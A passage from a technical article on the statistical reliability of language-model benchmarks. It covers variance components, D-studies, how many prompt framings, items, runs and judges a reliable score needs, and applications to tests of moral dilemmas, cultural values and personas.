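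Whether the framing affects comparisons between the groups also depends on the scale. On the observed scale, the gap between the groups shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10, which is an interaction between models and framings. On the log-odds scale, the gap is 2 under both framings, so there is no interaction. A safety team with a pass mark of 90% needs the observed scale, because it will apply the mark to percentages. A researcher who wants to know whether a framing acts on all models alike, even when some are close to 100%, has good reason to use log-odds.

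Hardy and colleagues argue that ordinary linear models overstate residual noise in pass/fail data and understate the shares of models and tasks, because the residual includes p(1 − p). This objection is fair for describing log-odds, but benchmark scores are percentages of actual answers, and p(1 − p) is a real source of error in them. Hardy and colleagues themselves use the observed scale to assess the level of a score, and say that their log-odds figures are only approximate guides to the stability of published rankings.

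The choice of scale can change how important wording appears. When Messing reanalysed the MMLU data with log-odds, the prompt terms' share of the variance rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Differences between questions within a category remained the largest source, at about 72% on the original scale and 71% with log-odds.

Readers also need to know whether a log-odds reliability includes the noise term of 3.29. Stanford AIMS Lab first defines an idealized version without it, as if one could observe the log-odds directly. In the invented case, the reliability of a single answer would be exactly 1 without the noise term and 1/4.29 = 0.23 with it.

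### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applied GLMMs to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Accuracy on the fixed questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) needs a different standard error from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). How much the two standard errors differ depends on how consistently a model answers each question.

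If a model always gets the same 83 of 100 questions right and the other 17 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, and further runs would add nothing. The standard error for generalized accuracy is still √(0.83 × 0.17/100) = 3.8 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. If the model instead has an 83% chance of getting each question right, one run of each gives a standard error of 3.8 points for both kinds of accuracy, and ten runs reduce both to 1.2.

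Real tasks lie between these extremes. NIST describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the models averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the answers to any one question varied more. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate more for "Formal Fallacies" than for "Penguins in a Table", which needs more questions.

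In NIST's comparison, the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. The GLMM gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it makes more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions, and the extra precision depends on those assumptions holding. An evaluator who also varies the wording has to add framing terms to the model, because the effect of another framing can't be estimated from variation between questions.

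### Three framings or six models

A variance estimated from a few framings or models is very uncertain, even if the study measured each of them perfectly. If their effects follow a bell curve and the estimated variance is 100, the 95% interval for the true variance is:

| Number of framings or models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27 to 3,950 |
| 6 | 39 to 602 |
| 20 | 58 to 213 |
| 42 | 68 to 163 |

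With three framings, an estimated standard deviation of 10 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 5 to 63 points. Adding items would measure each framing more precisely, but the estimate would still rest on only three framings. A Bayesian prior can at least exclude standard deviations above 50 points, which are impossible for percentages. Below that limit, the prior still strongly influences the estimate, so it is sensible to fit the model with two priors and report both results.

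Hardy and colleagues' estimates show how sample size affects precision in real data. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.78 between models and 0.79 between scaffolds. The 95% interval was 0.52 to 1.07 for the 54 models, but 0.06 to 1.74 for the 13 scaffolds, most of which appeared on only one benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. By the calculation behind the table, that many models would be enough to estimate the variance between models to within about 5%, but would not help estimate the variance between framings.

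Some quantities, such as the *minimum detectable difference*, are much easier to estimate than the variance between models. This is how far apart two scores must be before an evaluator can attribute the gap to the models rather than to measurement error. Anand calculates it as 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), where σ²(δ) is the relative error variance. For the invented test with 50 dilemmas, three framings and one run, σ²(δ) was 26.7, so two models' scores would have to differ by 14 points.

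In Anand's data, the interval for the minimum detectable difference was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100%. According to the table, having only 42 systems makes the second interval almost as wide as the estimate, and subtracting the noise from the variance widens it further. The minimum detectable difference has the narrower interval because it depends only on noise and interactions, which have many more degrees of freedom.

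The important interaction, between systems and judges, has only 41 × 8 = 328 degrees of freedom, although Anand mentions tens of thousands. That is still enough to estimate a variance to within about 15%. Taking the square root halves this uncertainty, which agrees well with the reported 7%. In a small study with four models and three framings, the interaction has only 3 × 2 = 6 degrees of freedom, so a variance estimate of 100 would have an interval from 42 to 485.

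### What to resample

Resampling whole dilemmas to get intervals for an ICC, as mentioned earlier, is a *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws dilemmas with replacement, so the same one can appear more than once in a sample. The evaluator should resample whatever a claim generalizes over. For a comparison of two named models, that means only the dilemmas. A claim about how reliably the test separates models in general requires resampling models as well.

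Resampling only the items ignores the variation between judges. Anand describes this method as what a careful author does today. In Anand's data it gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points on a five-point scale, while the minimum detectable difference for a single judge was 0.58 to 1.24 points. Resampling only the items would likewise leave out the differences between framings.

Resampling framings does not work well if there are only three. One draw in nine contains the same framing three times, and the variance between the drawn framings is a third too low on average. A *parametric bootstrap* avoids the repeats by simulating new models, items and framings from the estimated components. Anand used 600 to 800 such simulations. But if the estimated framing component is badly wrong, every simulated dataset will have the same error.

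### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may refuse to judge the nurse, or give an answer that the scoring program cannot read. The simple formulas for mean squares require a complete table, so the evaluator must then discard whole items or models. One of Anand's judges returned so many empty replies to longer prompts that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the study's 50 items. Some judges that reason before answering returned nothing because the limit on reply length left room only for a score.

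REML and Bayesian models can use the answers that remain, but they assume that, given the observed data, whether an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been. This assumption is reasonable for network failures but not for refusals, because a framing that triggers refusals may also change the answer the model would have given.

For example, under the oppose framing a model might answer 60 of 100 dilemmas, favour reporting in 45 of those, and refuse the other 40. Its score is 75% on the dilemmas it answered, but its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If the same model answers every dilemma under the approve framing, the difference between the two scores may partly reflect which dilemmas it refused under the oppose framing.

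Evaluators can report the refusal rate for each model and framing, and analyse refusal as a separate yes/no score. They can also repeat the main analysis with refusals counted first as favouring reporting and then as not favouring it. These steps will change little if only a few answers are missing. Messing, for instance, dropped three refusals and kept 141 items. Unlike refusals, unreadable answers may be recovered with a longer reply limit or a better scoring program. Repeating a prompt until the model stops refusing is a poor solution, since it measures only what the model says when it agrees to answer.

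### When kappa fits better

The ICC needs numbers. If a model can choose between reporting the nurse, speaking to the colleague and doing nothing, then coding the options as 1, 2 and 3 would make the ICC depend on an arbitrary order. *Cohen's kappa* only counts whether two answers match. It compares the observed agreement, p(o), with the agreement expected by chance, p(e):

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

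Suppose a model gives the same yes/no answer under two framings for 85% of dilemmas. If it answers "yes" half the time under each framing, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. If it answers "yes" 90% of the time under each, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is only 0.17. The framing changed 15% of the answers in both cases, so raw agreement should be reported alongside kappa.

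For yes/no answers, kappa has no real advantage over the ICC, because the absolute-agreement ICC calculated from the 0s and 1s has almost the same value when there are many dilemmas. The same is true of ratings from 1 to 5 if kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends Krippendorff's alpha for messier data because it can handle missing answers, ordered or unordered categories, and any number of raters (here, framings). If refusals are informative, the evaluator can treat them as a separate category instead of leaving them out.

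Neither kappa nor alpha separates the effect of a framing from run noise. An evaluator can partly separate them by also calculating kappa between two runs of the same framing. If that is 0.72 and kappa between framings is 0.70, most of the disagreement between framings would have occurred without any change of wording.

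## How many variants, items and runs a reliable score needs

Once evaluators have estimated the variance components, they can use a D-study to predict how reliable a test would be before running it. The calculation takes so little compute that they can compare dozens of designs.

Consider a new invented test, in which a fixed marking scheme gives each answer 0 to 100 points. All models get the same items and framings, and the purpose is to compare the models. A pilot produced these components:

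| Component | Size | Averaging divides it by |
|---|---|---|
| Model, σ²(m) | 40 | Nothing, because it is the signal |
| Model × item, σ²(mi) | 60 | Items |
| Model × framing, σ²(mf) | 20 | Framings |
| Model × item × framing, σ²(mif) | 80 | Items × framings |
| Run noise, σ²(e) | 100 | Items × framings × runs |

With 100 items, one framing and one run, the relative error variance is 60/100 + 20/1 + 80/100 + 100/100 = 22.4, and Eρ² is 40/62.4 = 0.64. The interaction of models and framings is the smallest component in the table, but it makes up 89% of the error because the test uses only one framing. Averaging over 100 items reduces each of the other error components to 1 or less.

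### What extra items, runs and framings buy

| Items | Framings | Runs | Answers per model | Eρ² | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.64 | 13.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 12.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 12.9 points |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 100 | 0.81 | 8.4 points |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 5.7 points |

Using ten times as many items raises Eρ² only from 0.64 to 0.66. Unlimited items would still leave the framing error at 20, so a test with one framing cannot exceed 40/(40 + 20) = 0.67. Ten runs of each prompt help even less, because they reduce only the run noise. But dividing the original 100 answers among four framings raises Eρ² to 0.81 with no extra calls, because the error from framings falls from 20 to 5 while the error from items grows only from 0.6 to 2.4.

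The ceiling also gives the smallest number of framings that could reach a target reliability R:

n(f) ≥ R/(1 − R) × σ²(mf)/σ²(m)

For a target of 0.90, this is 9 × 20/40 = 4.5, so the test needs at least five framings however many items it has. With 100 items, five framings give 0.89 and six give 0.90. The number of framings needed varies between tests. In the dilemma test of the earlier sections, the two components were 30 and 640, so one framing could reach 0.96.

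If the evaluator can collect B answers per model, with one run of each prompt, the best number of framings is about √(B × σ²(mf)/σ²(mi)). For 100 answers that is about six, but the exact number matters little. Five framings with 20 items give a reliability of 0.82, and ten framings with ten items give 0.80. For 1,000 answers, 18 framings with 55 items give 0.94.

Framings take human work as well as model calls, because someone has to write and check them. Six framings reach 0.90 with 81 items, or 486 answers per model, while ten framings need only 32 items, or 320 answers. The smaller set of framings is probably cheaper if each answer costs a fraction of a cent, and the larger set if each answer takes an AI agent an hour. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends pricing each facet separately and then finding the most reliable design for each budget.

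Extra runs are rarely the best use of model calls. The run-noise term is 100 divided by the total number of answers, so repeats reduce it no more than new items do, and new items also reduce other terms. Repeats are useful in the pilot, where they separate run noise from the three-way interaction, or when the evaluator has run out of items and framings.

An evaluator with a large pool of framings can also draw a new one for each item, as in the nested design described earlier. In this example, 100 items would then give an Eρ² of 0.94 with only 100 answers per model.

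A score is more reliable when a test has many items than when it has many versions of a few items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Going from five problems per template to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%, because the model tends to succeed or fail on all versions of a template. Those versions differ in more than phrasing, so the model's results on paraphrases of one item are probably at least as similar.

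### The same ceiling with judges

Anand derived this ceiling for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers, so the judge takes the place of the framing. With one judge and unlimited items, Eρ² approaches σ²(s)/(σ²(s) + σ²(sj)), where s stands for the systems under test and j for the judges. Anand credits the algebra to standard D-study theory and presents the measurement of the ceiling as the new contribution.

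Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. The items came from three public tests of open-ended answers and from a fourth set that Anand screened for items on which systems differ. A slightly different group of systems answered the fourth set. The judges included the six current models, the weak and outdated ones mentioned earlier, and a duplicate of another judge, reached through a different provider.

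| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Minimum detectable difference, 30 items and one of the nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 points |
| Screened items | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 points |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.71 points |

With unlimited items, the minimum detectable differences would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Their median was 0.17 points on the five-point scale, and all were smaller than the 0.54 points that one judge could detect with all 80 MT-Bench items. The improvements may be real, but differences of that size could also come from the choice of judge and items.

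Anand advises adding judges before adding items, but the MT-Bench figures support this less clearly than they seem to. The variance components from the nine-judge panel imply that a test with 30 items would need 25 judges to reach an Eρ² of 0.80. That level allows an error variance of about 0.011, a quarter of the variance between systems. The interaction of systems and items alone accounts for 0.286/30 = 0.0095 of that, leaving little for the judges' error. With 80 items, the same components imply that about five judges would be enough.

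Changing how the judges worked took fewer resources than adding more of them. Anand gave them MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers. On matched systems, items and judges, the highest reliability one judge could reach with any number of items rose from 0.62 to just under 0.80, so a single judge still could not meet a target of 0.80. The number of judges needed at 30 items fell from 18 to three. A target of 0.75 could then be met by either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77.

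In a smaller study of 11 systems, Anand asked the judges which of two answers was better, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so judges have to see every pair in both orders.

All these figures are for judges, not framings. Anand did not vary the framing of the items, and counted different prompt configurations as different systems. The algebra applies to any condition that all items share, but evaluators have to measure the ceiling for framings by varying the framing.

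### Three tests by Messing

Messing used D-studies to reduce the error in an average score, rather than to compare models. Effects that all models share therefore count as error. For one model at one temperature, and leaving out interactions with temperature, the error variance is

σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(f)/n(f) + σ²(if)/(n(i)n(f)) + σ²(e)/(n(i)n(f)n(r))

where f now stands for the wording of the prompt. Tests with several judges need further terms for the judges.

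The first application was AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing took 141 replies by four models to hazardous requests, and had three judges classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every reply under five wordings of the instructions and at three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination, for a total of 50,760 calls. Disagreement between judges accounted for about 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for about 4%.

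Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls. Keeping three judges and using all five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only a further 3% and take 120 times as many calls as the original design. Messing reworded the judges' instructions but not the requests sent to the four models, so the small effect of wording is weak evidence about whether rephrasing a dangerous request would change a model's reply.

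On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, Messing compared three ways of dividing the same number of calls. The first used one wording and ran every question three times. The second used one wording and ran each question once, so it covered more questions. The third followed the D-study, adding questions until it had used all 200 in the pool and then adding wordings. The third had roughly half the error of the usual single-wording test.

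Wording accounted for very little of the variance in the MMLU scores. But once a test has used every question in the pool, the choice of questions no longer adds error to the estimate of accuracy on that pool, so wording makes up a large part of the remaining error. The gain would be much smaller for accuracy on all similar questions.

Averaging can also improve individual judgements. In a propaganda audit, nine people judged which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured. Messing had three model judges classify the same responses under five wordings and three temperatures. Single combinations of wording, judge and temperature agreed with the human majority on 76.3% of responses on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures, as the D-study recommended, gave 80% agreement, better than 73% of the single combinations.

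Messing also had model judges rate political ideology on a scale. For these ratings, the usual 95% intervals contained the target only 49% of the time, while intervals that allowed for the other sources of error contained it 93% of the time.

### Where to spend the next calls

The practical rule is to use extra calls to reduce the largest contribution to the error, where each contribution is a component's size divided by the number of samples the design averages it over. In the invented test, run noise is the largest component, at 100, but with 100 items it contributes only 1 to the error, while the framing component contributes 20. An evaluator who looked only at the sizes of the components would add more runs and barely reduce the error.

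The writing exam in Brennan's teaching text is a closer comparison, with an Eρ² of 0.74 for three essay topics and two raters. The interaction between students and topics contributes 0.05 to the error, and the interaction between students and raters contributes 0.02. Adding a fourth topic raises Eρ² to 0.78 and requires eight readings per student. Adding a third rater instead raises it only to 0.77 and requires nine.

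For many tests of language models, the rule favours adding new wordings over repeating runs. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared the two for four models on three tests, with seven wordings of each question and five runs of each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between runs of the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between runs.

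The rule applies only to random facets, because a fixed facet such as polarity has no more conditions to add. It also assumes that new framings vary as much as those in the pilot, so it does not hold if the new framings are near copies of one prompt.

### How far to trust the prediction

A small pilot can be enough to find the main source of error. Messing suggests at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs, or about 180 calls. In simulations of Messing's method, the D-study correctly identified the most useful design change 98% of the time. But a pilot with one model cannot show whether framings affect some models more than others, so it cannot be used to estimate the ceiling for comparing models.

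Estimating the ceiling requires several models and framings. Suppose the pilot for the invented test had used four models and three framings. Even with no other noise, an estimate of 20 for the model-by-framing component would have a 95% interval from 8 to 97. The ceiling for one framing could then be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.83, and the minimum number of framings for an Eρ² of 0.90 could be anywhere from two to 22.

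*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and the paper projected that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise it to 0.51. Leaving out one benchmark raised the 0.25 estimate to 0.58, and restoring data that the researchers had excluded lowered it to zero. The projection depends on that estimate, so it is too uncertain to justify either running the larger test or rejecting it.

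The number of runs needed can be just as hard to determine. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) counted the brands that language models recommended. When the objects of measurement were combinations of models and questions, reliability was 0.84 with one run and 0.96 with five. When the objects were five prompts given to a single model, Gemini, reliability was only 0.27 with five runs. That estimate implied that 56 runs would reach 0.80, but the interval for the number of runs started at 19 and had no upper limit. The prompts' average counts were so similar that the data could not show whether the prompts really differed.

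Qiu found more encouraging results by checking predictions against data that the pilot had not used. From a pilot on 15 questions, Qiu predicted that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and measured 3.52. These figures are medians over 20 splits of the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. With pilots of only six questions, the errors reached 38%.

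Qiu's larger pilot took 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 of one full evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if the evaluator reused the pilot's results. Qiu also warns that the study does not show that estimates from one model can be used to plan another's evaluation.

The advice also depends on which conditions the pilot included. When Messing repeated the safety analysis with other judges, the item-judge interaction accounted for 61% of the variance with three closed models as judges and 28% with three open-weight models. Likewise, a pilot whose framings all ask for approval would provide no evidence about requests for advice. Messing also warns against applying the exact variance shares to tests with a different proportion of safe replies, or to analyses on another scale, such as log-odds.

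Eρ² also depends on which models are compared. If the models in the invented test were more alike, with a variance component of 10 instead of 40, six framings and 100 items would give an Eρ² of only 0.70. The minimum detectable difference would still be 5.7 points, so it is the better planning target for someone comparing two similar models. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take at least 18 framings, however many items the test had.

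### What the average means

Averaging over more items and judges can make a score more reliable without making it much more accurate. Anand compared language model judges with human experts on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. Going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised Eρ² from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. If all the judges prefer long summaries, for example, adding more such judges makes the scores more consistent but doesn't remove the bias.

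Averaging over framings also changes what the score measures, from how a model responds to one framing to how it responds to a framing drawn at random from the set. Suppose two models both average 60% correct. One answers 60% of the items correctly under every framing and the rest under none. The other has an independent 60% chance of success with each framing of every item. If users try five framings of each item, the first model succeeds every time on 60% of items and fails every time on the rest. The second succeeds at least once on 99% of items, but every time on only 8%.

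Faghih and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind in real models. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average over wordings on MMLU, but LLaMA-3's rate of answering correctly under all five wordings was 10.0 points higher, and its rate under at least one was 9.3 points lower. A user who can retry a failed question might prefer LLaMA-3.1, while a company that needs the same answer for every customer might prefer LLaMA-3. Evaluators who average over framings can report these two rates beside the average, using answers already collected.

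## Agreement across framings in tests of values, moral judgement and personality

Questions about values and personality have no answer key, so rewording them can change a model's answers much more than rewording a mathematics problem, where the existence of a right answer limits how much a capable model's answers vary. Researchers have recently given models many versions of such questions. Some tested whether one model keeps its ordering of moral dilemmas across versions, and others tested whether the differences between models or between personas persist. A high coefficient for one of these is little evidence of a high coefficient for another, as in the earlier example where one set of answers gave coefficients of 0.96 and 0.46.

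### Moral dilemmas as ratings and as yes/no questions

Huang's study is the largest of these, with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some models ran at several reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering, so there were 23 configurations. The study used 1.35 million calls. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Several models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis covers the other 18.

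In one part of the study, the models rated both courses on a numerical scale. Huang varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), its direction, and the question, which asked how acceptable the course was, how right it was, or whether one should take it. These choices give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 forms. The stance is the other course's rating minus the rule-keeping course's rating, after both are converted to a range of 0 to 1, so it lies between −1 and 1.

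The generalizability coefficient ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across the configurations. The dilemmas are the object of measurement here, so the coefficient measures how well one randomly chosen form preserves a single model's ordering of the dilemmas. It is high because a model's stances vary much more between dilemmas than between forms. The median standard deviation between forms was 0.14, while each configuration's stances spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 available points. If a model's stances had a standard deviation of 0.5 across dilemmas, the coefficient would be 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.14²) = 0.93.

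Huang's supplement also separates the disagreement between forms from the noise between repeats. In the median configuration, 90.2% of the variance across forms came from the form itself and 9.8% from noise between repeats. The largest share from repeats was 27.9%, in GPT-5.6-Luna at low reasoning effort. Repeating a question often produced exactly the same answer, so more runs would have improved agreement between the forms only slightly.

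The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 44.6% of the variance due to form, the largest share. The direction of the scale accounted for 19.9%, its interaction with the question for 25.3%, and the choice between 0–10 and 0–100 for only 2–3%. A person can consistently find an action acceptable without thinking that anyone should take it. Part of the 44.6% may therefore come from differences in meaning, which makes the agreement between forms more impressive.

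The coefficients of 0.79 to 0.97 do not apply to comparisons between models. Huang's tables give every configuration's stance on each dilemma and its spread across forms, from which one can estimate how well a single form would tell the configurations apart. Three of the dilemmas give very different results:

| Dilemma | Variance between configurations | Average variance between forms | Reliability of one form |
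|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (omission version) | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.81 |
| Lifeboat | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.53 |
| Tyrannicide | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.34 |

All the configurations leaned the same way on tyrannicide, so they differed little. The estimates are rough, partly because several configurations belong to the same model, but they show why the choice of object matters.

Gemini 3 Flash differed from the other models on a dilemma set in Rwanda, and the difference persisted across rewordings. Its stance was +0.99, with almost no variation between forms, while every other configuration's was below zero. Huang read a sample of its answers and found that its written reasons supported the same position. An evaluator who saw only that it disagreed with other models might have mistaken this for an error in reading the scale.

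### When "yes" and "no" change the verdict

The yes/no forms were much less stable. Huang used the crossed design described earlier to separate the effects of the answer word, its printed position and the affirmative verdict. The first column of figures below shows a simple check that many evaluators use. It is the share of answers supporting the harmful course when the question asks about approval, minus the share when it asks about opposition. All three configurations ran without reasoning.

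| Configuration | Approve minus oppose, with "yes" listed first | Part due to the answer word | Preference for the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −91 points | −70 points | +4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 points | −40 points | +3 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −8 points | −3 points | +42 points |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question asked about approval or opposition. The order of the options accounted for the remaining 21 points of its 91-point gap, so listing "no" first would have reduced the gap to 49 points. The exact figures for this model are uncertain because Huang could read only 43% of the planned sets of matched answers in full.

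Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been biased towards the word "no" itself, as Huang argues. A respondent with no view on a dilemma could also answer "no" twice, but it would still choose "B" both times when "A" stood for yes and "B" for no. Sonnet 4.5 did not, and its preference for either verdict was close to zero with those labels.

GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed the simple check, but with neutral labels it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, even though the design makes each verdict correct equally often for any fixed opinion. The preference appeared with all five pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings that Huang tested. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar preference of 26 to 32 points, but a gap of only 7 to 12 points on the simple check. Having no opinion would not explain these results, because it would lead to negative verdicts on both questions.

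Luna's preference nevertheless depended on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions, one asking about each course of action. The preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 13 with the labels A and B, and to between 7 and 13 points with the other two pairs tested. None of these preferences was clearly different from zero. The effect of the answer word, however, grew from −3 to −29 points. Changes in the model over time probably do not explain these results, because its average stance on prompts used in both rounds moved by only 0.001. The 42-point preference therefore reflects Luna's response to the verbs "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general tendency to affirm.

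A small framing effect can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy. A model that strongly favours one verdict gives it under every form, even if it has a strong bias that would show up on harder dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no effect of the answer word, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average effects are much weaker evidence. A test of how framing affects a model is therefore more informative if it includes dilemmas on which that model is close to undecided.

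More reasoning helped some models, but unevenly. A reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap from 91 points to about 21. Luna's gap stayed between 7 and 9 points at every setting, but its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 32 and then 22. An evaluator using only the simple check would have missed this improvement.

These biases largely cancel in a balanced average. Huang also asked models to state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of cases, and where both scored a reply, they agreed 99.3% of the time. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 both with the rating scales and with the average over balanced yes/no forms. Single yes/no questions could thus give badly misleading verdicts, even though the full set ordered the dilemmas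 in much the same way as the free-form replies.

### Positions on a cultural map

Comparing models is harder, because models may differ from each other less than dilemmas do. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map uses answers to ten survey questions to place countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Researchers have put language models on the same map and concluded that the models resemble Western countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how precisely the models' positions can be known.

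They gave the ten questions to 12 models under 30 system prompts, the background instructions that precede a question. The prompts combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model to answer as a human being. The questions themselves stayed the same. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked each question ten times under one of the prompts to measure run noise. For every model and question, they calculated

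(SD between runs + SD between prompts) / SD between models

where SD is the standard deviation. Three of the 120 model–question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs, or 42%, and exceeded 2 in 14 of them. The median was 0.87 and the maximum 5.56.

A ratio of 1 does not mean that noise makes up half of the variance, because the formula adds standard deviations instead of variances. Suppose the standard deviation between models is 1. If all the noise comes from prompts, a ratio of 1 means a noise variance of 1² = 1, and the ICC is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If runs and prompts contribute equally, the noise variance is only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the ICC is 1/1.5 = 0.67. The same conversion gives these ranges for other values:

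| Noise-to-signal ratio | ICC if all the noise has one source | ICC if runs and prompts contribute equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.87 (the median) | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5.56 (the maximum) | 0.03 | 0.06 |

These are absolute-agreement coefficients for one answer to one question, because a tone that moves every model the same way still adds to the noise. The equivalence is rough, since an ICC pools the noise of all the models and this ratio uses the noise of one. The denominator is also uncertain. With 12 models, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate, so a measured ratio of 1 is compatible with anything from 0.6 to 1.4. The count of 49 pairs therefore depends on many ratios near the cutoff, but this uncertainty is less likely to explain the 14 pairs above 2.

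Reliability varied greatly between questions. The median ratio was 0.00 for an index of autonomy, 0.42 for respect for authority and 1.38 for whether abortion is justifiable. Closely related models also differed. GPT-4o-mini had a median of 0.00, while GPT-4o had a median of 1.14 and exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that their parser may have misread the wording of GPT-4o's answers, which they could check by reading the raw replies.

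Claude Sonnet 4.6 was queried at deterministic settings, so its measured run noise was zero on every question and its ratios are minimum values. Its results also show that counting changed answers can mislead if the size of the changes is ignored. On the justifiability of homosexuality, its answer differed from the one it gave under the reference prompt for 25 of 29 prompts, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

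The original wording of a question also affected reliability. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused the survey's own question about how important God is. The new wording was less reliable across the whole set, with a median ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's wording.

Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries, even after averaging over the ten ways of describing a human respondent. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Some of the movement was common to the models. For example, the combative tone raised the average position on the secular axis by 0.51.

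The broad conclusion about Western values still held. Under the neutral tone, all ten models that answered every question, including Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map. Two others, Llama3.1-8B and the Arabic-language AceGPT-7B, refused some questions and so could not be placed on the map. The evidence for which half of the map models occupy is much stronger than the evidence that a particular model resembles a particular country.

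Nguyen and Ahmad compare their result with 2025 work by Khan and colleagues, who tested five leading models with cultural questionnaires. The models' answers were unstable, their alignment on some issues did not predict alignment on others, and prompts could not reliably steer them towards a given culture. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, that work did not separate variation between repeated runs from the effects of prompts. Both studies found the models' cultural positions unreliable, but there is no common coefficient for comparing the degree of unreliability.

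### Five personas and 625 ways to prompt them

Schwager and colleagues asked whether differences between personas are larger than the effects of equivalent prompts. They tested 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five personas and rated 44 statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and further statements from a questionnaire on "dark" traits such as narcissism. Combining the personas with the 625 prompts described earlier gave 3,125 prompts for each statement.

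The researchers read the probability that a model assigned to each of the five options instead of sampling answers, so run noise did not affect the results. They compared two sets of probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of scale steps that probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If a model is certain to answer 3 under one prompt and equally likely to answer 3 or 4 under another, half of the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5.

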